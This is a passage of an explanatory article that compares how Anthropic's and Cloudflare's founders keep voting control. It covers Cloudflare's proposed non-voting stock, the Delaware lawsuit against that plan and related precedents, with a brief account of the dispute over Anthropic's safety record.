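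The best available evidence on how the founders might use their control is Anthropic's record, which is disputed. Mowshowitz thought the S-1 played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published the day before he made that criticism, reproduced a long reply by Dario Amodei to another critic. Amodei listed measures that he said had been costly for the business, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for state AI laws. He conceded that Anthropic had made mistakes, and called "strong antibodies against corporate power" a healthy feature of a free society. Mowshowitz accepted that many of the measures were costly for the business, but thought Anthropic could be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough.

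### Cloudflare's non-voting stock

In May 2026, the same month as Prince's post, Cloudflare's board asked stockholders to amend the company's charter to create a new class of non-voting stock. The proposal appeared in the company's May 29 proxy statement, which sets out what stockholders will vote on, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary* (2026). A special governance committee had evaluated the company's share structure and recommended changes. The board supported every proposal on the ballot.

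Non-voting stock can help founders who want to sell shares without losing control. Cloudflare has had two classes of stock since it listed in 2019, one with a single vote per share and another, which the founders hold, with ten. The ten-vote shares generally lose their extra votes when the owner sells them.

Suppose a founder owns 10 million of a company's 100 million shares, and the founder's shares have ten votes each while all others have one. The founder has 100 million votes against 90 million for everyone else, or 52.6% of the vote. If the founder sells half the holding and the sold shares drop to one vote each, the founder has 50 million votes against 95 million, or 34.5%.

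Now suppose the company first gives every stockholder one non-voting share for each share they own. The founder sells all 10 million of their new shares and keeps the old ones. As before, the sale reduces the founder's ownership from 10% to 5%, but the founder still has 52.6% of the votes.

It is not clear how closely Cloudflare's plan followed this model, but the stockholders who sued objected to the same result. According to Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan*, they asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most major disputes over US company law, to block the plan because it would let the co-founders sell billions of dollars in stock and keep voting control. Prince and Michelle Zatlyn are the co-founders who still lead the company. Cloudflare answered that the plan was a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged.

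Each side has a reasonable point. Founders with most of their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of it. If selling means losing control, they may lose interest in the company or refuse to let it issue new shares. But the other stockholders bought into a company whose founders would lose votes as they sold. Removing that limit benefits the founders, and the more they sell, the less they personally lose from a bad decision.

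Delaware judges look closely at deals in which a controlling stockholder gets something the others do not. *Weinberger v. UOP*, the case about directors' divided loyalties, also established that such a deal may have to be fair in both process and price. A 2025 change to Delaware law made these deals easier to defend by generally protecting a controlling stockholder if a properly informed committee of disinterested directors approves the deal in good faith, or if most votes cast by disinterested stockholders are in favour. Cloudflare's special committee could matter a great deal under that rule, provided its members were independent of the co-founders.

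Earlier disputes of this kind ended without a full trial. Google settled a suit over its non-voting shares in 2013, and later paid stockholders more than $500 million because the new shares traded below the old ones. Facebook dropped a similar plan in 2017, days before trial. Mark Zuckerberg had wanted to keep control while giving away most of his shares, much as Anthropic's founders now plan to do.

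No ruling, settlement or withdrawal at Cloudflare had come to light by early December 2026, and neither had the result of the stockholder vote.

### How the two structures compare

| | Anthropic | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the founders' votes | One special share that always carries 50.1% | Shares with ten votes each |
| Purpose of the new stock | To give the founders a majority they did not have | To let the founders sell without losing votes |
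| Ownership needed for control | Can fall far below 1% | Depends on how many ten-vote shares they keep |
| Directors open to the founders' votes | Three of seven | All nine, three each year |
| Main outside check | The Trust, which elects four directors | Independent directors and the courts |
| Legal purpose | Balance profit with a public benefit | Ordinary business corporation |

Anthropic's founders have more secure voting control than Cloudflare's. Their 50.1% of the vote does not depend on how many shares they own, as long as they keep the minimum needed to stay in the group, and new stock cannot dilute it. Cloudflare's founders would still have to keep enough of their ten-vote shares, although non-voting stock would make that much easier.

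Cloudflare's founders have more control over who sits on their board than Anthropic's founders do. Founders with most of Cloudflare's votes can decide the election of every director, but only three of the nine seats come up each year, so replacing a majority through elections takes two annual meetings. Most of Cloudflare's directors are independent, but they need the founders' votes to stay in office. Anthropic's founders cannot vote out the Trust's four directors, and would have to change or overrule the Trust to remove them.

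Stockholders at both companies can sue, but on different grounds. The Cloudflare plaintiffs object to a change in terms after they invested. Buyers in Anthropic's public sale would find that complaint hard to bring, because they could read about the founders' majority before they bought their shares. Anthropic added the special share after its earlier investors had put in their money, but it asked for their approval.

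Prince is on the founders' side in the Cloudflare case. Reading his gift of the *Politics* as an objection to founders holding power therefore requires explaining why his own company was asking stockholders for non-voting stock in the same month. He could consistently have thought that an AI company needs stricter limits than an internet infrastructure company, but he is not known to have said so. He was also probably not responding to the plan for Anthropic's founders, which The Information did not describe in detail until four months after his post.
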